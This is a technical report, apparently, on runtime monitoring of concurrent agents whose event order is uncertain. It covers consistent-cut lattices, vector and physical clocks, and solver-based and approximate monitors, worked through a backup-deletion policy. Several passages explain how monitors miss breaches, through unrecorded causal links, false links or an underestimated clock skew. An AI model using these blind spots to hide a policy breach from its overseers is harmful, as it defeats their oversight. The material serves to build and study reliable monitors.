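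The consistent cuts form a lattice, which means that any two of them have a smallest consistent cut containing both and a largest one contained in both. Taking the larger of the two event counts for each agent gives the smallest cut containing both. Every event in this cut comes from one of the original cuts, which also contains the event's predecessors, so the new cut is consistent. Taking the smaller counts gives the largest cut contained in both. Every event in this cut belongs to both original cuts, and so do its predecessors, so this cut is consistent too.

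An upward path in the lattice starts at the empty cut, adds one event at a time and ends at the cut that contains every event. Every cut along the way is consistent, so the path adds each event after its predecessors. The order in which it adds them respects → and is therefore an interleaving. Conversely, the first k events of any interleaving form a consistent cut, since all their predecessors come earlier in the sequence. There is exactly one path for each interleaving.

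The number of events in a cut is its level, and each path passes through one cut at every level. The lattice is useful because many paths share cuts. Two agents with ten events each and no messages between them have 184,756 interleavings but only 121 cuts. The number of cuts also grows quickly as agents are added, however.

### Possibly and definitely

A debugger may have to stop a program when some condition holds across several processes. In a distributed system, it can't determine which path the program took through the lattice, so it can't always determine whether the condition ever held. Cooper and Marzullo (1991), in *Consistent Detection of Global Predicates*, replaced this question with two that can be answered. A condition *possibly* held if it was true at some point on at least one path, and it *definitely* held if it was true at some point on every path.

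Every consistent cut lies on at least one path, so a condition possibly held if it is true at any consistent cut. The algorithm builds the lattice one level at a time, starting from the empty cut. It returns "yes" when it finds a cut where the condition is true, and "no" if it passes the final cut without finding one.

For *definitely*, the algorithm looks for a path that avoids the condition. At each level it keeps only the cuts reachable without passing through a cut where the condition is true. If no cuts are left at some level, every path passes through a cut where the condition is true, so the condition definitely held. If the final cut remains, at least one interleaving avoided the condition.

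In the backup example without messages, the condition "a rotation is running" is true at (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1). At level 1, the algorithm for *possibly* finds (0, 1), while the algorithm for *definitely* discards (0, 1) and keeps (1, 0). At level 2, the algorithm for *definitely* can reach (2, 0) and (1, 1), and it discards (1, 1). From (2, 0), the only cut it can reach at level 3 is (2, 1), which it also discards. No cuts are left, so a rotation was definitely running at some point. *Definitely* does not mean *always*, since "no rotation is running" also definitely held at some point: it is true before the first event.

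Babaoğlu and Marzullo give an example in which two processes change the variables x and y. The lattice has only one consistent cut at level 7, and x equals y there, so every interleaving passes through a state in which they are equal. The condition y − x = 2 is true at only two cuts, which some interleavings avoid. A monitor that requests a snapshot of the joint state could receive one of those two cuts even if the actual run passed through neither, so a consistent snapshot can show a possible state that never occurred.

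The monitor can build a complete level only when no missing report could add a cut to it. The counters in an event's timestamp add up to the lowest level at which the event can appear, which is level 4 for the deletion with timestamp (2, 2). The monitor can therefore complete a level once the counters in every agent's latest report add up to at least that level. An agent that sends nothing can delay the monitor, and Marzullo and Neiger point out that without a limit on message delays, there is no limit on how long detection may take.

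These algorithms check conditions on the state at a cut, but the backup policy also depends on how the system reached that state. The interleavings cdre, crde and rcde all pass through (2, 1), where agent 1 has deleted the data and agent 2 is rotating backups. The deletion was harmless in cdre, where it came before the rotation, but broke the policy in the other two. Cooper and Marzullo acknowledge that conditions on whole histories are more powerful than conditions on states, but they chose states because programmers find them simpler to use.

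If a condition on the state stays true once it becomes true, then *possibly* and *definitely* are equivalent, as Babaoğlu and Marzullo note. All interleavings end at the same final cut, so if the condition became true in one of them, it is true at that cut and therefore in all of them. This equivalence doesn't extend to breaches, even though a breach can't be undone, because two interleavings can reach the final cut with different histories, only one of which contains a breach.

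### A set of automaton states at each cut

In *Online Efficient Predictive Safety Analysis of Multithreaded Programs*, Sen, Roşu and Agha solve this problem by attaching to every cut the set of states that the policy automaton could be in after some interleaving of the cut's events. Their work concerns threads, which are parts of one program that run concurrently and share memory, but the method works equally well for agents.

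Write S(C) for the set at cut C. At the empty cut it contains only the automaton's starting state. For any other cut,

S(C) = ⋃ δ(q, x), over every event x that could come last in C and every state q in S(C without x).

The algorithm applies the update rule for state sets along every edge of the lattice. When two paths meet at a cut, it takes the union of their state sets. It doesn't need to track the paths separately, because the automaton's next state depends only on its current state and the next event.

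The algorithm holds in memory one level of the lattice and a queue of events that it may still need. For each cut in the level, it checks which queued events can come next, using the same counter comparison as causal delivery. For each event that can, it computes the new cut and its set of states. If another path has already produced that cut, it merges the two sets. When the next level is complete, the algorithm deletes the old one and any events it no longer needs. It issues a warning as soon as the violated state appears in any set.

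A monitor can delete old levels and still detect a breach, because the automaton never leaves the violated state. But deletion removes the path to the breach, so a monitor that has to show an operator which order would break the policy must store extra information about the paths.

Without messages, the backup example has nine consistent cuts, because each agent can have completed zero, one or two events.

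| Level | Cut | Events in the cut | Automaton states carried in | State set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | none | start | {idle} |
| 1 | (1, 0) | c | idle, by c | {idle} |
| 1 | (0, 1) | r | rotating, by r | {rotating} |
| 2 | (2, 0) | c, d | idle, by d | {idle} |
| 2 | (1, 1) | c, r | rotating, by r; rotating, by c | {rotating} |
| 2 | (0, 2) | r, e | idle, by e | {idle} |
| 3 | (2, 1) | c, d, r | rotating, by r; violated, by d | {rotating, violated} |
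| 3 | (1, 2) | c, r, e | idle, by e; idle, by c | {idle} |
| 4 | (2, 2) | c, d, r, e | idle or violated, by e; idle, by d | {idle, violated} |

Histories that reach (2, 1) can leave the automaton in different states. On the edge from (2, 0), agent 2 starts a rotation after agent 1 has deleted the data, so the automaton moves from idle to rotating. On the edge from (1, 1), agent 1 deletes the data during the rotation, so the automaton moves from rotating to violated. Event e then changes the set of possible states from {rotating, violated} to {idle, violated}. The other edge into the final cut contributes only idle, which is already in the set.

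A breach is therefore possible but not definite, and the monitor's verdict is "undecided". The verdict matches the table of six interleavings, but the monitor did not have to list them. It held at most three cuts at any one level, and no set contained more than two states.

If agent 2 sends a message after e and agent 1 receives it between c and d, then d has the timestamp (2, 2) on the clock that counts only relevant events. No consistent cut can then contain d without both r and e, which removes (2, 0) and (2, 1) and leaves seven cuts. The final cut can now be reached only from (1, 2), whose set is {idle}, so the final set is also {idle}. The three remaining interleavings, cred, rced and recd, all keep the policy, so the verdict is "kept".

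These three still include cred, in which agent 1 relies on a check it made before the rotation. If agent 1 had received the message before its check as well, only recd would remain. An engineer worried about outdated checks could therefore have the agent wait for the message before checking the backup.

Proving a breach requires two messages. Suppose agent 2 announces the start of the rotation, and agent 1 receives the announcement after its check but before deleting the data. Agent 1 then reports the deletion, and agent 2 receives the report before ending the rotation. Then r → d and d → e, which leaves six cuts and only the interleavings crde and rcde. The final set is {violated}, so the breach is definite. Marzullo and Neiger describe the same pattern with processes that switch lights on and off. Two lights were definitely on together if one came on causally after the other came on and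 causally before the other went off.

Without any messages, these four events can never show a definite breach of the backup policy, because the deletion might have come before r or after e. Cooper and Marzullo recognise that their method can detect only what can be learned from the messages between processes.

### What the tool found, and at what cost

In *Runtime safety analysis of multithreaded programs*, Sen, Rosu and Agha (2003) introduced Java MultiPathExplorer (JMPaX), a prototype that predicts errors in Java programs from runs in which no error occurred. Version 2.0 uses the algorithm above. It automatically adds the code that records events and can handle threads that start or stop during a run.

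The main example is a reservoir controller in which one thread measures the water and the other adjusts a valve. The rule applies whenever the reservoir holds more than 30 million gallons. The water must then have stayed above 26 million since it last passed that mark, and the valve must have been more than 55% open at every later step.

In the observed run, the valve reached 60% before the water reached 31 million, so the program followed the rule. But the threads did not coordinate these steps, and in another interleaving with the same causal order, the water reaches 31 million while the valve is only 50% open. Four of the six interleavings in the lattice break the rule. JMPaX can warn of this fault after a single successful run, whereas an ordinary test would have to run one of those four by chance.

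To limit the work, JMPaX can restrict each level to a window of w cuts. A window of one cut checks only the order in which the events arrived, while an unlimited window covers every interleaving. For a trace of t events and an automaton of size m, the windowed check needs memory proportional to wm and time proportional to twm in the worst case. Sen and colleagues don't report measured running times or how many faults the tool found in existing programs. The evidence for the method is a convincing small example and a worst-case bound, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a large system.

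The window is also less suitable for a multi-agent monitor than these figures suggest. Sen and colleagues assume that events arrive in the order in which they happened, so the real run is known and the window can be centred on it. They drop orders that are possible but unlikely, such as one that swaps two events that happened far apart in time. If the real order is unknown, a monitor can't reliably centre the window on the real run, which may then fall outside it and leave a verdict of "kept" unjustified.

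A warning also means something different in the two settings. For JMPaX, the real run had no violation, and a violating state in the lattice shows that the program could fail under different timing. Cooper and Marzullo likewise say that in debugging, a possible error almost certainly indicates a bug even if it didn't occur this time. For a monitor that doesn't know the real order, the violating state may have just occurred. Either way, the warning is a good reason to fix the coordination between the agents.

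### Influence that the messages don't show

The main weakness of causal order is that it includes only the influences the system records. Lamport gives the example of a person who enters a request on one computer and then phones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on another computer. The first request came before the second, but the computers have no record of the call, so the system treats the requests as concurrent, and the second may receive the lower timestamp.

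Babaoğlu and Marzullo describe a more dangerous case, which they take from earlier work on real-time systems. A steam pipe bursts, which causes a pressure drop further along the pipe. Two sensors report these events to a controller, but the report of the pressure drop arrives first, so the controller applies more heat. When the report of the burst arrives, the heat appears to have burst the pipe. The pipe acted as a communication channel between the two places, but no message recorded this causal link.

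Agents have many channels of this kind. Agent 2 might write "rotation finished" in a shared file, and agent 1 might read the file and then delete the old data. If the log contains only direct messages, the monitor still has nine cuts and an undecided verdict. It counts the orders crde and rcde as possible, although neither could have happened.

A missing causal link adds possible orders of events to the lattice but doesn't remove the real one. Definite verdicts therefore stay correct but become rarer, as they do when a model includes extra behaviours. In practice, operators may see so many possible breaches that they begin to ignore them.

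A false link is worse because it can rule out the order that actually occurred. Suppose agent 1 issues c and d in one turn, the runtime starts both at once, and the monitor numbers them in the order they appear in the transcript. The clocks would then show c → d even if the deletion took effect first. If the policy depended on this order, the monitor could report "kept" after a breach. Engineers therefore have to update the clocks where the effects happen.

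Sen and colleagues' method for shared memory suggests how to record influence through files and databases. Each shared item has two vector clocks of its own. The write clock W reflects the latest write, and the access clock A reflects all reads and writes so far. When an agent with clock V uses the item, it first adds 1 to its own counter if the event is relevant, and then updates the clocks:

- For a read, V becomes the larger of V and W, counter by counter. A then becomes the larger of A and the new V.
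- For a write, V becomes the larger of V and A, and both A and W are set to the new V.

A write thus comes after every earlier access, and a read comes after every earlier write. Two reads with no write between them stay concurrent, since neither can affect the other. A lock lets only one thread at a time enter a section of code. JMPaX treats the lock as an item and treats acquiring or releasing it as a write to that item.

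Suppose the backups are listed in a shared catalogue, and the true order is cred. Agent 1 reads the catalogue during its check, so c has the timestamp (1, 0). Agent 2 writes to it at the start and end of the rotation, so r has the timestamp (1, 1) and e has (1, 2). If the deletion doesn't touch the catalogue, d has the timestamp (2, 0). The monitor can tell that c came before r, but not where d falls relative to r and e, so cdre, crde and cred all remain possible and the verdict is "undecided". If the deletion instead has to read the catalogue as part of the same operation, d has the timestamp (2, 2). Only cred is then possible, and the verdict is "kept".

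This works only if the system updates the clocks in the same indivisible step as the access. Otherwise two operations could take effect in one order and update the clocks in the other, which would create a false link.

People are harder to include. An operator might see on a status page that the rotation has finished and tell agent 1 to go ahead. If the instruction includes the timestamp of e, the runtime can merge it into agent 1's clock as it does with any other message's timestamp. Lamport proposed this for the phone call and noted that it makes the user responsible for passing on the timestamp. He alternatively proposed physical clocks that agree closely enough to order the two requests without any record of the call.

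## Using imperfect clocks to rule out orders

Roughly synchronized clocks can rule out many orders of events that the messages between agents allow. The monitor needs a bound on the clock skew, which is the largest difference between any two agents' clocks at the same moment. If one event's timestamp is earlier than another's by more than this bound, it must have happened first.

Suppose agent 1's clock shows 9.0 seconds at the backup check c and 10.0 at the deletion d, while agent 2's clock shows 10.3 at the start of the rotation r and 12.0 at its end e. If r came before d, agent 1's clock showed at most 10.0 when agent 2's showed 10.3, assuming agent 1's clock never runs backwards. The clocks therefore differed by at least 0.3 seconds at that moment. If the skew is at most 0.2 seconds, this is impossible, so the deletion came before the rotation and the verdict is "kept". If the skew can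 be as large as 0.5 seconds, either order is possible and the verdict is "undecided".

| Skew | Pairs the clocks can't order | Possible interleavings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | none | cdre | kept |
| 0.5 s | d and r | cdre, crde | undecided |
| 1.5 s | d and r, c and r | cdre, crde, rcde | undecided |
| 2.5 s | d and r, c and r, d and e | all except recd | undecided |
| 3.5 s | every pair from different agents | all six | undecided |

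Clocks can also prove a breach without any messages if the deletion's timestamp is later than r's and earlier than e's, in each case by more than the skew. At a skew of 0.5 seconds, this holds for deletions with timestamps between 10.8 and 11.5. Once the skew reaches 0.85 seconds, half the recorded length of the rotation, no timestamp can meet both conditions.

Clocks and messages together can order events that neither could order alone. Suppose the skew is 0.5 seconds and a third agent sends agent 1 a message at 12.6 by its own clock. Agent 1 receives the message and then deletes the data at 12.3 by its slower clock. The timestamps of e and d differ by 0.3 seconds, which is less than the skew, and no message connects the two events. But e's timestamp is 0.6 seconds earlier than the sending's, which is more than the skew, so e came before the sending. The sending came before d because agent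 1 received the message before deleting the data. The rotation had therefore ended before the deletion.

### Timed versions of possibly and definitely

*Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks* (Stoller, 2000) gives each event an interval from its earliest to its latest possible time. An event *definitely occurred before* another agent's event if its interval ends before the other's begins. Each agent's own events keep their recorded order. If every clock stays within 0.25 seconds of a time server, d happened between 9.75 and 10.25 and r between 10.05 and 10.55. These intervals overlap, so either event could have happened first. The skew between two such clocks can reach 0.5 seconds, twice the maximum error of a single clock.

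Stoller treats events as instantaneous, so the width of an interval depends only on how accurate the clocks are. But the comparison is valid for any interval that contains the moment when the event takes effect. A runtime that logs the start and end of a tool call could therefore use an interval from the start minus the clock error to the end plus the clock error. Long calls may then add more uncertainty than the clocks do. In 2000, Stoller put the usual synchronisation error at a few milliseconds on local networks and a few tens of milliseconds across the internet, whereas a large deletion can take seconds.

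Replacing the causal order with this clock-based order changes which cuts count as consistent, which gives timed versions of *possibly* and *definitely*. Stoller adds a stricter test called *Inst*, short for "instantaneously", which requires a single joint state that satisfies the condition and that the system certainly passed through. Suppose a deletion is logged as running from 11.0 to 11.6 and the rotation from 10.3 to 12.0, with a clock error of up to 0.25 seconds. The deletion had begun by 11.25 and didn't end before 11.35. The rotation was certainly running throughout that time, so the two overlapped.

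*Definitely* is weaker because different interleavings may satisfy the condition in different states. In the backup example, even if the clocks are too poor to order anything, a rotation was definitely running at some point. But the interleavings cdre and recd share no cut at which it was running, so *Inst* does not hold. An *Inst* report is more useful to an operator because it identifies an actual state to investigate.

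Clocks can also help order events that no message connects. A lease is a lock that expires at a set time, so one agent can lose it and another can take it without any communication. A monitor that relies on causal order treats the expiry and the new lock as concurrent, and may report that both agents possibly held the lock at once. Stoller's timed version can avoid this false alarm if the gap between the two events is larger than the skew. It also needs no changes to the agents' messages, which helps when an engineer can't modify part of the system. Larger skew leaves more joint states to check, which makes detection slower and less conclusive.

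### Letting a solver search the orders

If a policy includes a deadline, the verdict depends on when events happened as well as their order. Ganguly, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Runtime Verification of Metric Temporal Properties for Cross-Chain Protocols*, monitor such policies for exchanges between blockchains, which are shared ledgers kept by separate networks of computers. In their main example, Alice and Bob swap tokens held on two blockchains whose clocks may disagree. One rule requires Alice to collect Bob's tokens within eight time units and forbids Bob from collecting hers before she does.

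The method measures time in whole units. If any two clocks differ by less than two units, an event with timestamp 4 may have happened at time 3, 4 or 5. The monitor passes these possibilities to an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints or proves that none exist. The solver searches for a path through the lattice of consistent cuts. Both the clocks and the messages determine which cuts are consistent. The solver must also assign each event a time within the range its timestamp allows, so that times never decrease along the path.

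The monitor then queries the solver for a solution that breaks the policy and for one that keeps it, so it never has to generate every interleaving. If both exist, the verdict is "undecided". For the backup policy at a skew of 0.5 seconds, the solver could return crde, which breaks the policy, and cdre, which keeps it. At 0.2 seconds, it would find no breach.

Long traces still produce difficult problems, so Ganguly and colleagues divide each trace into segments. Each segment also includes events from one skew-length before its start, because their order relative to the segment's first events may be unknown. After each segment, the monitor rewrites the policy as a rule for the rest of the trace. In one version of the swap, the first segment leaves two possible rules, because Alice may have four or three time units left. The second segment satisfies the four-unit rule and breaks the three-unit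 one, so the trace is undecided. The monitor uses the set of remaining rules much as it would use a state set.

In tests on simulated systems, Ganguly and colleagues found that running time grew exponentially with the skew and with the rate of events. Shorter segments reduced the running time until setting up the extra solver problems took more time than the shorter segments saved. In the standard test, two processes each produced ten events a second for two seconds, only about 40 events in total, with a skew of 15 milliseconds. The test ran on a server with 112 virtual cores. Each process's events were 100 milliseconds apart, far more than the skew, so the clocks left few possible orders. These tests give little reason to expect the method to keep up with many busy agents.

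The blockchain tests included 1,024 logs of the two-party swap, which varied the steps Alice and Bob took and whether they took them late. A single simulated blockchain stood in for the two real ones. The protocol allowed 500 milliseconds for each step, and when the skew was about that long or longer, the same log could produce both verdicts. Ganguly and colleagues therefore advise against deadlines comparable to the skew. Similarly, a monitor can't reliably enforce an agent policy such as "delete only within one second of checking the backup" if the clocks may differ by a second.

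### Faster monitoring with more undecided verdicts

A monitor can avoid most of this search if it accepts some unnecessary "undecided" verdicts. *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues, 2024) treats each agent's output as a value that stays constant between changes, such as 0 when no rotation is running and 1 when one is. Clock skew makes the time of each change uncertain, so the method gives each change an interval of possible times. It then divides the timeline at the endpoints of these intervals.

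For each agent and each piece of the timeline, the monitor lists the sequences of values that could occur there. Suppose a rotation starts between times 1 and 5, and another agent's interval divides the timeline at 3. Between 1 and 3, the rotation value may stay at 0 or change from 0 to 1. Between 3 and 5, it may change from 0 to 1 or already be 1. The monitor combines these lists across agents and evaluates the policy on the results, one piece at a time.

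The approximate monitor is faster because it does not check whether its choices for different pieces are consistent with each other. It may therefore consider a run in which the value changes from 0 to 1 both before and after time 3, although the log contains only one start. Under a rule that forbids two rotations from starting in this period, an exact monitor would report "kept", while the approximate one would report "undecided".

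The approximate set contains every run that the clocks allow, and may contain others. If the log and the skew bound are correct, the method therefore can't clear a real breach or report a false one, but it may return "undecided" when an exact monitor would give a definite verdict.

Bonakdarpour and colleagues report that their approximate monitor ran up to six orders of magnitude faster than exact monitoring with a solver. Their tests included synthetic data, a swarm of drones that must keep their distance from one another, and a water distribution system. The loss of precision depends on the policy and on how the agents behave, and in some cases the approximate monitor alone was not very precise. The approximate monitor can also serve as a filter, with the exact monitor running only when the approximate verdict is "undecided". This combination gives the same verdicts as exact monitoring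 and was substantially faster on average. It saves no time on a trace that really is undecided, because the exact monitor still has to run.

The method is also limited for agents that communicate often, because it orders events using each agent's own sequence of events and the clocks, but not the messages between agents. If a message proved that the rotation had ended before the deletion, but the timestamps of the two events were within the skew, the monitor would still treat both orders as possible.

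### Waiting for late events

A monitor that works while the agents are running also has to determine how much of the past it can judge, since events may reach it late. In Henry, Jéron and colleagues' *Distributed Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2024), each part of the system has its own monitor, and the monitors send their events to one another. Messages on each channel arrive in order and are never lost, but they can take any length of time.

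The monitor records the timestamp of the latest event it has received from each agent and takes the earliest of these timestamps. It can then judge the run up to that time minus the error of a single clock. Suppose the clock error is 0.25 seconds and the monitor has received agent 1's events up to 14.0, but agent 2's only up to r at 10.3. Agent 2's missing events must have timestamps of at least 10.3, so none of them happened before 10.05. The monitor can so far judge the run only up to 10.05, even though it has almost four more seconds of events from agent 1.

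When e arrives with the timestamp 12.0, the monitor can evaluate the run up to 11.75. It can then establish that both d and r have happened, but their timestamps are too close together to determine which came first, so the verdict becomes "undecided". Waiting longer can bring in missing reports, but it won't resolve the order of d and r, because later timestamps add no information about that order if the monitor has only the bound on clock error.

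For the part of the run that the monitor can't yet evaluate, Henry and colleagues store each possible state together with the events still to be placed. An event near the limit may have happened on either side of it, so the monitor keeps both possibilities. When new reports arrive, it updates them instead of starting again.

As with vector clocks, one silent agent can delay every verdict. A language model may spend minutes on a response without producing an event, and a monitor can't distinguish this silence from a slow connection. Henry and colleagues suggest sending empty events after long inactivity, and Stoller suggests having a process report that its state has not changed. For agents, the runtime could send these reports while the model is working. The delay before a verdict would then depend mainly on how often the runtime sends them and how long they take to arrive.

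### When the assumed skew is wrong

The guarantees above hold only if the real skew stays within the assumed bound. If the bound is too small, the monitor can rule out the actual order and give a definite but false verdict. Suppose the monitor assumes a bound of 0.2 seconds, but agent 1's clock is 0.4 seconds behind agent 2's. The deletion with timestamp 10.0 then happened at 10.4 by agent 2's clock, after the rotation had started at 10.3, so the monitor reports "kept" even though there was a breach.

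It can also cause a false accusation against an agent. If agent 1's clock is instead 0.4 seconds fast and the deletion is timestamped 10.6, the deletion happened at 10.2, before the rotation. But 10.6 is more than 0.2 seconds after r and well before e, so the monitor reports "broken". An exact solver would make both mistakes, because the constraints it receives rule out the correct order.

A skew bound that is too large never rules out the real order, but it can leave the verdict undecided, as a bound of 0.5 seconds would in both examples. Overestimating the skew is therefore safer when a definite verdict can authorise an irreversible action.

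A fixed bound has to cover the worst moment of the run. Stoller's intervals avoid this because their width can change from one event to the next, based on the error estimates that clock synchronisation software provides. The monitor can then order more events when the clocks agree closely and fewer when synchronisation gets worse. This helps only if the software's estimates are reliable.

Messages can sometimes show that the bound is wrong. Suppose the clocks are assumed to differ by at most 0.5 seconds, agent 2 sends a message at 12.0 by its clock, and agent 1 receives it at 11.4 by its own. The receipt must come after the sending, so the clocks differ by at least 0.6 seconds. A monitor that combines clocks and messages finds no possible interleaving, so it should report an error and stop relying on the bound. If agent 1's clock were fast instead of slow, the same message would just seem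 to have taken longer to arrive. Only a message in the other direction could expose the error, and only if it arrived quickly enough.

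## What tracking every branch costs

The time and memory needed for monitoring when the order is unknown depend on four numbers that are easy to confuse. The first is the number of interleavings, which are the total orders that fit the evidence. The second is the number of consistent cuts, which are the joint positions the agents could have passed through. The third is the number of cuts on a level, since a monitor that works level by level keeps only one level in memory, plus the next while building it. The fourth is the number of possible states the monitor stores for each of those cuts. Without messages, the backup example has six interleavings, nine cuts, at most three cuts on a level and at most two states per cut. The four numbers differ much more in longer runs.

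### Orders, cuts and levels

Suppose k agents produce m events each, and nothing shows how one agent's events fall among another's. All km events can stand in a row in (km)! ways. Only one of the m! arrangements of an agent's events keeps that agent's own order, so the number of interleavings is

(km)! / (m!)ᵏ.

In a cut, each agent's count can be anything from 0 to m, so there are

(m + 1)ᵏ

cuts, all of them consistent because no messages link the agents. The number of cuts on a level is the number of ways to choose k counts between 0 and m that add up to that level. It is largest halfway through the run. For ten events per agent, the formulas give these figures:

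| Agents | Interleavings | Consistent cuts | Most cuts on one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184,756 | 121 | 11 |
| 3 | about 5.55 × 10¹² | 1,331 | 91 |
| 5 | about 4.83 × 10³¹ | 161,051 | 8,801 |
| 10 | about 2.36 × 10⁹² | about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | about 1.0 × 10⁹ |

Adding a third agent to the first two multiplies the number of interleavings by 30 million but the number of cuts by only 11, because many interleavings pass through the same cuts. The state sets add little if the monitor tracks only the policy automaton, since each set can contain at most as many states as the automaton has, which is three for the rotation policy.

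The number of cuts still grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent produces just ten events, a program that processes a million cuts a second would need about seven hours for ten agents and about 21 million years for twenty.

Memory may run out sooner than time. The average level holds roughly mᵏ⁻¹/k cuts, and the widest can hold several times as many. In *Space Efficient Breadth-First and Level Traversals of Consistent Global States*, Chauhan and Garg (2017) tested an ordinary level-by-level search on seven benchmarks, and it exceeded a 2 GB memory limit on three. Their own method used less than 60 MB on each of them. It regroups the events into sequences, numbered so that an event's causal predecessors are always in its own sequence or a lower-numbered one. The program can then compute the next cut on a level directly from the current one, much as someone might list in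 order all the numbers whose digits add up to 12, so it never has to store the whole level.

The method still visits every cut, and Chauhan and Garg acknowledge that it is sometimes slower. It works better for conditions that depend only on the cut itself, such as "a rotation is running", because the program can check each cut and then discard it. The backup policy depends on the order of events, and the state set at a cut is computed from the sets on the level below. A program that had discarded those sets would have to recompute them.

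### How synchronisation reduces the numbers

A single message can noticeably reduce the number of interleavings and cuts. Chauhan and Garg give an example of two processes with three events each, in which the second event of one process must come before the second event of the other. That requirement reduces the number of interleavings from 20 to 10, the number of cuts from 16 to 12, and the maximum number of cuts on a level from four to two.

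Barriers have a much larger effect. A barrier is a point that every agent must reach before any agent may continue, so every event before it precedes every event after it. If barriers divide a run into b rounds, with r events per agent in each round, the number of cuts is

b((r + 1)ᵏ − 1) + 1,

because the last cut of one round is also the first cut of the next. The table applies this to ten agents with ten events each, counting only those events and not the messages that implement the barriers.

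| Synchronisation | Interleavings | Consistent cuts | Most cuts on one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 2.36 × 10⁹² | about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | about 1.0 × 10⁹ |
| One barrier, after five events each | about 2.41 × 10⁸⁷ | 120,932,351 | 4,395,456 |
| A barrier after every event | about 3.96 × 10⁶⁵ | 10,231 | 252 |
| One agent acts at a time, in a known order | 1 | 101 | 1 |

With a barrier after every event, the program that needed seven hours would finish in about a hundredth of a second, even though there are still far more interleavings than any computer could list. The number of interleavings is therefore a poor guide to whether monitoring is feasible.

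Clocks can have the same effect without making the agents wait. If each agent acts once a second, all at the same clock readings, and the clock skew is less than a second, the monitor can order any two events from different seconds. Only events from the same second remain unordered, which gives the same 10,231 cuts.

Regular synchronisation slows the growth in the number of cuts as a run gets longer. Without it, each new event adds a cut for every combination of the other agents' positions. If all k agents wait at a barrier after each event, every round adds only 2ᵏ − 1 cuts. A monitor can then keep up with a run of any length, provided there are few enough agents. With 30 agents, even one round has more than a billion cuts.

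### Joint states of the agents

The state sets can become very large if the monitor tracks the agents and tools as well as the policy. Sampath and colleagues' valve and pump, with four states each, had sixteen joint states. Ten agents with eight local states each have 8¹⁰ = 2³⁰ joint states, a little over a billion. At one bit per joint state, a single state set takes 128 megabytes. The subset construction would be infeasible here, because a table of every possible set could need 2 to the power 2³⁰ entries.

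The number of joint states per cut matters only when the log leaves the agents' states uncertain. A cut specifies how far each agent has got, so if each agent's own events determine its local state, the cut has exactly one joint state. Unobserved steps and ambiguous results make more joint states possible. For example, if all ten agents have just had a call time out, and each call either took effect or didn't, the timeouts alone give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible joint states at the same cut.

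The monitor could instead store ten separate sets of two states, or 20 entries in all. This loses no information if the ten outcomes are independent. But if two of the agents were trying to acquire the same lock, at most one can have succeeded. Separate sets can't rule out the case in which both hold the lock, which could leave a verdict undecided unnecessarily.

The memory needed for each cut is multiplied by the number of cuts. A monitor that kept a full set of 2³⁰ bits for every cut on the widest level of the ten-agent run would need well over 100 million gigabytes. Real sets are usually much smaller, but nothing guarantees this when the monitor starts.

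### An algorithm that takes time nᵅ

For a fixed policy automaton, the number of cuts gives an upper limit on the monitor's running time. In *Predictive Monitoring against Pattern Regular Languages*, Ang and Mathur (2024) study how far any other method can improve on that limit. Their input is one recorded run of a concurrent program and a regular language, a set of sequences that some finite automaton recognises. The language might contain every sequence that breaks a policy. Certain events are independent, meaning that they may swap places when adjacent. Ang and Mathur ask whether repeated swaps can turn the run into a sequence in the language.

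In the backup example without messages, c and d are independent of r and e, so swaps can turn any of the six interleavings into any other. The recorded order is then only a starting point, and it can differ from the order in which the events happened as long as it is consistent with all the ordering information the monitor has.

Ang and Mathur describe an algorithm that Bertoni, Mauri and Sabadini published in 1989. The algorithm takes time of order nᵅ, where n is the total number of events and α is the largest number of event types that are all independent of one another. If each agent's events have a fixed order, α is at most the number of agents and usually equals it.

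The algorithm is essentially the one that attaches a set of automaton states to every cut. A cut is determined by its latest events, the ones that no other event in the cut depends on. These events are independent of one another, so a cut has at most α of them, and each is one of n events. There are therefore on the order of nᵅ cuts. With the automaton and α fixed, each cut takes constant time to process, so the total time is also of order nᵅ.

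The expression nᵅ describes how the time grows, not how long a particular run takes. Ten agents with ten events each have 100 events in total, so nᵅ is 10²⁰, but there are only 2.6 × 10¹⁰ cuts because each agent contributes a tenth of the events. If each agent produced twenty events, there would be about 640 times as many cuts. Doubling the length of a long run multiplies the number of cuts by nearly 2¹⁰.

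When the order is known, a monitor needs one step per event and a fixed amount of memory. Ang and Mathur note that large concurrent programs routinely produce runs with millions of events. Even with only two agents, a million events split equally give 2.5 × 10¹¹ cuts. At a million steps a second, checking them all takes nearly three days, compared with one second when the order is known.

With language-model agents, α can be larger than the number of agents. When LangGraph's ToolNode starts five calls from one turn together, as it did in Khan's experiment, their effects can occur in any order, so one agent acts like five. Five effects that can occur in any order have 32 cuts, compared with six for a fixed sequence.

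### Why no general method is much faster

Ang and Mathur show that even a cleverer algorithm is unlikely to avoid most of the cuts if it must handle every regular policy.

Even a simple rule can require unbounded memory to check. Suppose three agents should act in strict rotation (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and so on), and the monitor has no information about the order of events from different agents. Some possible order follows the rule exactly when all three agents have produced the same number of events. The monitor therefore has to compare three counts that can grow without limit, which it can't do with a finite number of states. If the order were known, a finite automaton could check the rule by tracking whose turn it was.

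The limit on running time comes from a search problem called orthogonal vectors. The input is k lists, each containing n rows of zeros and ones. The task is to choose one row from each list so that, in every column, at least one of the chosen rows has a zero. Trying every combination takes about nᵏ steps.

Ang and Mathur translate this problem into monitoring. Each list becomes a thread, which this report calls an agent. The agent goes through its rows in order, producing an event labelled with the column number for every zero and a separator after each row. The language contains every sequence that has an unbroken block of one or more events for column 1, then one or more for column 2, and so on to the last column.

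For example, suppose agent 1 has the rows 11 and 01, and agent 2 has the rows 01 and 10. Agent 1 produces only a separator for its first row, which has no zeros, and then "column 1" and a separator for its second. Agent 2 produces "column 1", a separator, "column 2" and a separator. If agent 1's "column 1" comes immediately before agent 2's "column 2", the two events form the required block, which corresponds to agent 1's row 01 and agent 2's row 10. Together, these rows have a zero in each column. Agent 2 can't form the block alone, because a separator always comes between its two column events.

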